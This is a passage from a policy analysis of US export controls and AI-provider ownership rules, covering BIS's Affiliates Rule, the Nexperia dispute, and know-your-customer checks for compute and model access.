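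BIS published the new rule in the Federal Register (2025), and it took effect on 29 September. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together held 50% or more, directly or indirectly, and it counted stakes the same way as OFAC. If a company's listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest set applied to the company. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this made the rule broader than OFAC's.

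BIS also addressed uncertainty about ownership, which Anthropic's 2025 announcement did not. An exporter who knew that a listed company held shares in a customer, but could not work out how many, had to determine the size of the stake, find an exception or get a licence before shipping. If Longshan were on the Entity List and an exporter saw its name among Brightquay's shareholders without a percentage, the exporter could not assume that the stake was below half. An exporter who saw only Palmgrove's name would not have had this duty, but strict liability would still have applied to the sale if Longshan turned out to be behind Palmgrove.

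If a listed entity held a significant minority stake in the customer or shared directors with it, BIS required extra checks but did not automatically require a licence. BIS chose the 50% threshold mainly because exporters already used that figure for sanctions, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

The rule did not cover American companies, so it would not have applied to Aivres, the California server maker that supplied Megaspeed, even if Inspur owned every share.

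### How many companies it added

The published estimates come from firms that sell ownership data, and they have a commercial interest in a large number.

Shortly before the rule appeared, Kharon (2025) estimated that it would add "thousands" of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions to the 3,396 parties already on the Entity List. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) put the number at tens of thousands worldwide. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese companies, which it described as a more than fifteenfold increase over the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already listed. But its count includes companies that have closed or lost their registration and are unlikely to be making purchases. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had any active subsidiaries above the threshold.

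Sayari's best example is Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador. Fiberhome, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns 51% of it, and an Ecuadorian company owns the rest. Sayari says it shows no outward sign of a foreign parent, although its name contains "fiberhome". An exporter checking only the official list would still have missed it, but would have found Fiberhome immediately by looking up its shareholders in Ecuador's company records.

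BIS expected the rule to have a much smaller effect on its own work. When it suspended the rule, it estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year. The number may be small because most of the thousands of added companies never buy anything that needs a licence, or because BIS expected exporters to drop these customers without applying, since it refuses many applications for listed companies. The estimate fits either explanation, so it is weak evidence of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

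### Nexperia

The rule had its most dramatic effect on Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that was not itself on the Entity List. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, employs about 14,000 people and makes basic chips, such as transistors, for cars and consumer electronics. BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, and a 50% rule would extend Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

Nexperia's managers anticipated the problem and in late 2023 asked the Dutch economics ministry to help them gain recognition as a Dutch company, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, resisted the changes this would have required. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave, according to court papers described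 in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) adds that the officials also wanted more separation between Nexperia and Wingtech.

On 30 September, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency supply law for the first time. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). In October, in a separate case brought by company officials, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

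Karremans denied acting under foreign pressure. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government acted because the chief executive had improperly moved money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. There was also independent evidence of poor management, as judges found that Zhang had made Nexperia order $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. But the government also said it had been trying to get Nexperia exempted from the Affiliates Rule. The rule probably explains the timing of the intervention, but the conflict inside the company was older and might have led to a court case anyway.

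China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. Much of Nexperia's assembly takes place in China, so the block also affected customers in Europe. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after China had begun to ease the block. By then the company had effectively split. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and South-East Asia that severely disrupted production.

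A year later, Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, were still in dispute. Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says that breaching the order could cost it up to €300 million, that it will appeal, and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

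The court-appointed officials are now asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech calls the plans expropriation, which the officials deny. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. So although the Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, the prospect of such rules still affects who will own the company.

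The Nexperia case also shows a weakness in counting shares. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns Nexperia but can no longer cast most of the votes. A 50% ownership test would treat Nexperia as Wingtech's company even though a court has taken control away from Wingtech.

### Suspension and extension

China's Commerce Ministry called the rule "extremely egregious", according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics makers need. Under an agreement the two governments reached on 30 October, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and China suspended its new controls in return, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* by Egan, Fisch and colleagues. The suspension covers companies with listed owners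 in any country, so subsidiaries of listed Russian companies also benefited from the deal with China.

Shortly before the one-year suspension ran out, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its own suspension of certain mineral restrictions by two months, according to *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (International Business Times, 2026). The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

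Even while the rule is suspended, a company that acts as a front for a listed one is off limits, and BIS can still list subsidiaries individually. Baker McKenzie advised clients in 2025 to expect more such listings. BIS's listing of seven companies in the Megaspeed case, two weeks after it extended the suspension, fit that prediction. But listing companies one at a time is slow, which was one of BIS's main reasons for adopting the rule.

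Anthropic's contract rule stayed in force throughout. Beijing has less to offer a company than a government, particularly a company that does not sell in China, so Anthropic had little reason to bargain the rule away. Anthropic could still drop the rule at any time without giving notice in the Federal Register.

### What six weeks in force can show

The six weeks are a poor test of whether the rule kept American technology away from listed companies. A temporary licence let exporters keep supplying covered companies in allied countries, along with many joint ventures that had an American or allied partner. Goods already in transit could arrive until 29 October. Because the licence covered deliveries to the Netherlands, the rule had probably not stopped any shipments to Nijmegen when Karremans intervened.

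Restructuring and enforcement also take much longer than six weeks. An owner who wants to sell down to 49% has to find a buyer, and OFAC fined GVA Capital four years after the last events in its case. BIS has not published a count of the sales that exporters refused because of the rule, and both suspension notices left public comments for later.

The six weeks do show how governments react to such a rule. A European government took emergency powers over a company that the rule had barely begun to affect, and China was willing to disrupt Europe's chip supply in response. They also show that openly recorded subsidiaries are fairly easy to list, since WireScreen had its count within three weeks using ownership data it already held.

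### A screening example

An AI provider would have to run such a test on its own customers, and even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 business customers, and its ownership rule covers 500 of them. Its automated check finds 60% of the covered companies and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The check catches 300 of the 500 covered companies and misses 200. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 companies that the rule does not cover, or 1%, so only 23% of the flagged companies are covered. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these figures at a time.

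| Covered customers | Share found | Share of others flagged | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 1% | 300 | 200 | 995 | 23% |
| 500 | 90% | 1% | 450 | 50 | 995 | 31% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.1% | 300 | 200 | About 100 | 75% |
| 500 | 90% | 5% | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 50 | 60% | 1% | 30 | 20 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 1% | 1,200 | 800 | 980 | 55% |

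The second row optimistically assumes that the provider could find 90% of the covered companies instead of 60% without raising more false alarms. The easiest way to catch more hidden subsidiaries is to flag vaguer signs, such as a parent in the British Virgin Islands, which also fit many innocent companies. The row with 90% found and 5% wrongly flagged is probably more realistic. In that row, the provider would catch 150 more covered companies than in the original example and wrongly flag nearly 4,000 more innocent ones.

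The provider should therefore have someone review each flag before closing an account. Suppose that each review takes two hours, and that reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged companies that are covered but wrongly refuse 5% of the flagged companies that are innocent. In the original example, the reviews would take 2,590 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The provider would refuse 270 covered companies and about 50 innocent ones. A large AI company could afford these reviews, and the innocent companies could appeal.

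Without a fine, the provider would make more money by keeping every flagged customer, including the 300 it had correctly identified. Suppose instead that the fine for serving a covered company is $100,000, the government catches one case in ten, and the provider cannot review the flagged customers. Since 23% of them are covered, each carries an expected fine of about $2,300. The provider would save money by refusing every flagged customer that brought in less profit than that, and most of those it refused would be innocent. Strict liability would therefore give providers a reason not to ignore covered customers, but it would also push them to refuse small customers on weak evidence. A legislator could limit these refusals by reducing the fine for sellers who carried out a reasonable review.

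### Revenue and companies with Chinese parents

An Anthropic executive expected the 2025 rule to cost the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a noticeable but bearable sum. The quoted estimate does not specify a period, but if it meant $200 million a year, that would have been about 4% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at more than $5 billion a year at the time. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the forgone revenue at several hundred million dollars.

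Anthropic has not published a breakdown of either figure, and it benefits politically from appearing to make a sacrifice. The actual loss may be smaller than the forgone sales. Engineers who switched from a company account to a personal subscription were still paying Anthropic. If Anthropic was short of computing power, as AI companies often are, it could sell the freed capacity to someone else. But spending on AI has grown quickly since 2025, so the excluded companies might be spending far more by now.

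Some of the harm falls on companies that are Chinese only in their ownership, such as Volvo Cars and Riot Games, whose staff would have to compete without Claude against rivals who can use it. Applying the rule to Nexperia is harder to defend, since its Chinese owner has lost most of its voting rights and is fighting the company in court.

The Affiliates Rule let such companies ask BIS to exclude them from their owners' restrictions, and BIS expected about 35 requests a year. A provider could offer a similar procedure and ask for evidence that the owner cannot direct the company or get access to its work. Nexperia could submit the court's ruling, but Volvo would find it harder to provide evidence because Geely can still replace its board. If the provider received a few dozen requests a year, it would have time to read each one carefully.

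### Do refused customers move to Chinese models?

Another objection is that exclusion helps Chinese AI developers by sending them customers, which would raise their revenue and make more software depend on their models. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint made this argument about the US government's nationality order of June 2026, which he expected to "push scale for Chinese open-source models".

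Chinese models were popular by then. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. But the government issued its order on the Friday evening of the week the ranking covers, so the order cannot explain most of that week's usage.

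Price is a better explanation. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch between models, so it probably attracts developers who care about price. Many large companies buy directly from a provider and do not appear in its figures. The ranking therefore shows that many customers choose Chinese models when American ones are available, but not what customers do after an American provider refuses them.

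An ownership rule also excludes far fewer customers than the June order did. Many of those it excludes belong to groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own models and would use them for much of their work anyway. As long as OpenAI and Google still accept some Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, a company that Anthropic refuses there can also switch to another American frontier model. Anthropic then loses the revenue, but Chinese developers gain nothing.

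If all the American providers adopted the rule, more of these companies would have to use Chinese models. Supporters of exclusion can reply that the rule is meant to leave the companies with weaker tools. DeepSeek itself estimated in 2026 that its models were three to six months behind the best ones. That handicap probably outweighs what DeepSeek gains from the extra customers if they are doing AI research, but probably not if they are doing routine work such as summarising invoices.

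The fear of losing access may matter more than the refusals themselves. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected companies and governments to respond to the June order by looking at alternatives, including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Chinese models. A published ownership threshold should cause less alarm than an order issued on a Friday evening, because most companies can see that the threshold does not apply to them. A European firm with a 45% Chinese shareholder cannot be as sure, and might reasonably build its products to run on more than one model.

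A provider could answer much of the substitution argument by applying the ownership test only to its most capable models. A covered company summarising invoices could then use an older Claude model instead of DeepSeek, and Anthropic would keep some of the revenue. As announced in 2025, Anthropic's rule applies to all of its models.

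## Know-your-customer checks on compute and model access

The main alternative to an ownership threshold is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the seller establishes who a customer is, who owns or controls it and how it plans to use the service. Ownership is only one of the facts the seller collects. A 45% Chinese stake would not by itself trigger a 50% rule, but it might lead a seller doing a KYC check to ask about the customer's lenders and directors.

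AI companies can make these checks when they rent out computing power, or "compute", for customers to train and run their own models, and when they give customers access to a finished model such as Claude. Researchers proposed checks on compute first, and US export rules have required them for some data centres since November 2026.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting the same chips through a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because a cloud company, unlike a chip seller, can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut off its access.

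The checks would apply only above a threshold, measured in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate each customer's total from its invoices without looking at its data or code. The companies would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without completing the check.

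The proposed checks resemble a bank's. If Brightquay wanted to rent that much computing power, it would have to provide:

| Subject | What Brightquay would provide |
|---|---|
| Identity | Incorporation papers, registered office, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers |
| Owners | Mr Shen's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and ID number |
| Purpose | An outline of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone it would sublet to |
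| Source of funds | An explanation, if it is unclear where its capital comes from |

The cloud company would check the answers against government registers and look for warning signs. These include a name on the Entity List, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, internet addresses or large data flows there, and a request for far more computing power than today's best models need. It would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of whom it had served or refused. The question about funds would have helped with Megaspeed, whose money came mostly from creditors.

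Egan and Heim proposed requiring a licence only for companies on the Entity List, a much milder rule than Anthropic's. They wanted the government to find out what Chinese customers were doing before deciding whether to restrict more of them. Longshan is on no list, so under their proposal it could have kept renting through Brightquay, but the government might have learned of the arrangement.

Egan and Heim expected some customers to evade the checks by splitting a large project into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers did when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. They proposed that cloud companies share information about customers, although competition law might limit this. They also had some hope that the federal database of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help against shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from the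 database, which weakens that part of the proposal.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for a much larger group. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer used the infrastructure for, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The checks would have covered beneficial owners, including anyone who owned 25% or more of a customer. A cloud company would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

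The identity checks originated in an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to combat malicious cyber activity. Egan and Heim had suggested building on that order, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for customers training frontier models. The 2024 proposal had a similar structure and would not have excluded Chinese-owned customers as a group.

The authority for the reports on AI training came from a separate order by President Biden, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

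### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The government then turned to chip exports. Earlier opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that cloud access was not an export also covered rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule largely avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips that go into a data centre rather than for each rental.

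The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. It works as follows:

1. A supplier plans to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad.
2. It finds out whether the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to restricted companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
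3. If the supplier knows that the data centre will do so, it needs a licence. BIS decides each application on its merits.
4. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence.

The arms-embargo group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

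An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one installation across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers all "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as one.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

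The supplier's duty depends on what it knows, unlike the strict liability that OFAC applies in civil cases. But US export rules treat a supplier as knowing something if it is aware that it is very likely true, and a supplier that deliberately avoids asking can still be liable. A Malaysian operator therefore cannot protect its supplier by keeping its tenant list secret if everyone in the trade knows the tenants are Chinese.

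The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips to recommend videos. But the same chips can train a language model, and it is hard to make sure that ByteDance uses them only for recommendations. Egan and Heim pointed out that cloud companies often cannot see what a customer is running, although the way the chips are networked gives some indication.

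A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Data centres in the United States are a large gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build them there and use them from abroad. Longshan's engineers could work on a large cluster in Texas without a licence, though they would need one if it were in Malaysia.

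In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on the chips themselves by reopening a way to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said this move, together with growing interest in Congress in restricting cloud access, sent mixed signals about the purpose of the controls. The sales have their own KYC condition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January rule takes into account how the buyer screens users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

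### Converting the threshold into chips

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies the speed by the length of each number in bits:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

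Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

**A data centre could therefore provide restricted companies with up to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold.** That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. The limit is the same for the H200 because it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia's newer B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 60,000 TPP, so around 200 of them reach the threshold.

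An earlier US rule was less strict on small buyers in countries it did not treat as adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let one buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The November rule abolished the earlier rule, which the government had never enforced.

The new threshold is also much lower than the one Egan and Heim had in mind, although it measures the capacity a customer can use at once rather than the total work the customer does over time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If 757 H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take a little over two years to do that much work. A company below the threshold could therefore still train a model of GPT-4's size, but the model would be badly out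 of date by the time it was finished.

### The headquarters test inside the rule

To apply this rule, a data centre must find out where each customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Applying Anthropic's ownership rule requires similar information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires suppliers and data centres to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted places. Compute KYC therefore doesn't avoid the problem of hidden owners. If Brightquay rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the operator would have to trace its ownership through Palmgrove to Longshan, using the same registers and databases as anyone else.

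The summary of the licence requirement does not give an ownership percentage. The requirement clearly covers Brightquay while Longshan is its ultimate parent. It probably does not cover Horse Powertrain, the engine maker in which Geely and Renault each hold 45%, because neither is obviously its parent. The operator would discover Geely's stake during its checks, but the stake might not make a licence necessary. Longshan could also leave the restricted group by moving its real headquarters to Singapore, as it could under Anthropic's 2025 wording.

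The rule has an important advantage over an ownership test because it covers the data centre's users as well as the owners of the company that runs it. An ownership check on Megaspeed found nothing, but a check on its customers would have found Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

The threshold applies to what a data centre provides to restricted companies, which suggests that their use has to be added together. Ten unrelated Chinese companies renting 76 H100s each would rent 760 in total, enough to cross it. An operator that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has to know the parent of every tenant, including those that rent only a few dozen chips.

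### What happened in the first weeks

Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that they told data-centre companies they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia had earlier refused only customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A total ban is easier to administer than counting TPP, and a chip seller loses little if other buyers are waiting. But the ban also shuts out a Chinese start-up that wants to rent 20 chips, which the rule allows.

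Data centres that had bought chips for Chinese tenants bear much of the cost. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, and that their rental prices fell about 7% in a month. The rule was in force for only a week of that month, so it may not explain all of the fall. Nanos and colleagues say banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold.

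These reactions show that sellers take the rule seriously, but it is too early to know how much capacity Chinese companies have lost. Some of what they used to rent may reappear in American data centres.

Checks on a data centre's customers also do nothing about chips that never reach the data centre. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records as shipments to China. Legitimate trade through third countries accounts for some of this gap, and the figures include ordinary servers. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is better evidence of AI hardware. The estimate also uses private data that the firm sells.

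### Identity checks for model access

A company that only wants to use Claude or GPT does not need to rent chips, so checks on compute will not stop it. The model provider, or the cloud platform that resells the model, has to do its own checks.

Anthropic's identity check for businesses confirms that a company exists and that one person there has a valid photo ID. OpenAI introduced a similar check in April 2025 for organisations that want API access to some of its more advanced models. One person submits a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

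That limit makes large numbers of fake accounts more expensive. With one document per account, the operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would have needed almost 25,000 documents, but they could have bought forgeries. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake sold realistic images of fake identity documents for $15 each, and that its reporter used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. At that price, 25,000 documents would cost about $375,000, which Alibaba could easily afford. A check that also compares the document with a live selfie is harder to beat, but evaders can pay real people to complete the check.

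If the operators had used only 1,000 accounts, each would have needed 640 exchanges a day instead of about 26, and a provider would have been more likely to notice. Identity checks therefore help partly by making usage monitoring more effective, even when some forged documents get through.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are much less effective against a company like Brightquay, which would pass either check without lying. To catch Longshan, the provider would also have to ask about ownership, which would make an ownership test part of its KYC check.

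### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

Providers check customers more thoroughly before giving them capabilities that could help someone write malware or develop a biological weapon. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens some restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity and for approved teams at companies. In 2025 it had started a programme that gave vetted life-science organisations a less restricted model. Anthropic has offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations.

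Vetted-access programmes require customers to show who they are and why they need a capability before they can use it, whereas an ownership rule admits customers unless the provider finds a reason to refuse them. Vetting suits dangerous capabilities because relatively few people have a legitimate use for them, and those people, unlike fake accounts, usually have an employer or a professional record that a reviewer can check.

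Researchers have proposed extending the approach. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested restricting cyber capabilities more tightly as they become more dangerous, while giving defenders priority at every level. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul proposed that a model give sensitive answers only to verified users with a suitable reason to receive them, because the same question can be harmless from a vaccine researcher and dangerous from someone else.

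Both proposals are designs, without tests of how many impostors would get through. They also would not restrict most of the access that worries Chris McGuire. A Chinese programmer who uses Claude to write ordinary software never requests a dangerous capability, so a system that checks credentials only for dangerous requests would not check who employs that programmer.

### Accuracy, cost and privacy

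Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many false identities its checks catch, or how many honest customers they turn away. The best evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, in which banks barely distinguished risky companies from harmless ones.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. That figure is a poor guide to what an AI provider would pay, because it covers much more than identity checks and comes from a firm that sells compliance services. The history of enforcement is more relevant. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored a reporting duty for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. A model provider that skips a voluntary check faces no such penalty.

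The two kinds of KYC differ considerably in how much private information they require. A cloud company can measure a customer's computing power from its bill, and it collects documents from a fairly small number of companies. A model provider that verified all its users would hold, or have a contractor hold, ID documents and face scans from millions of people. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting documents once it has checked them, but it then has less evidence if it later investigates an account.

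### A few large buyers and millions of small ones

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, and few companies can pay for them. Egan and Heim therefore expected most cloud customers to be far above or far below their threshold. Using a model, by contrast, can cost a few dollars, so a model provider has customers of every size, from students to banks.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a thorough ownership check costs $2,000. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13.3 million, so the check would add 0.015% to the bill. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, and the same check would cost more than eight times that. A data centre can therefore afford to investigate every large tenant, while a model provider can afford to investigate only its biggest customers and has to rely on automated checks for the rest.

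It could choose whom to investigate based on their spending, but customers can split up their use of a model much more easily than a training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so ten groups of 76 chips in separate data centres are a poor substitute for 760 chips in one. Requests to a model don't depend on each other, so a company copying Claude's answers gets the same material from 25,000 small accounts as from one large account.

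A threshold on computing power is therefore harder to evade than one on API spending, at least when the customer is training a model. The difference is smaller when the customer is only running a finished model. A Chinese company could run copies of its model in several unlinked data centres, each below 12,000,000 TPP, and send each user to whichever one had spare capacity.

The table compares the four kinds of check. "Monitoring" means looking for suspicious patterns in how customers use a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did to detect distillation.

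| Check | What the seller needs to know | Whom it stops | How it fails | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | The customer's shareholders and ultimate parent | Openly owned subsidiaries, such as Alibaba's Singapore arm | The owner hides or sells down, or staff use personal accounts | The provider, in lost sales, and harmless companies with Chinese owners |
| Compute KYC | Who uses the chips, how many, and where the user's parent is based | Companies renting large clusters abroad to train models | Smugglers divert the chips, tenants hide their parent, or the customer rents in the United States | Data centres and chip sellers, and small Chinese tenants that sellers refuse anyway |
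| API KYC | Which real person or company is behind each account | Casual evaders and cheap fake accounts | Evaders forge or borrow documents, or a real company does not disclose its owner | The provider, and every user who hands over an ID |
| Monitoring | Patterns in requests, often across many accounts | Large-scale distillation and visible misuse, whoever is responsible | It acts after some outputs have gone, and ordinary work for a restricted owner looks normal | The provider, and users whose requests it examines |
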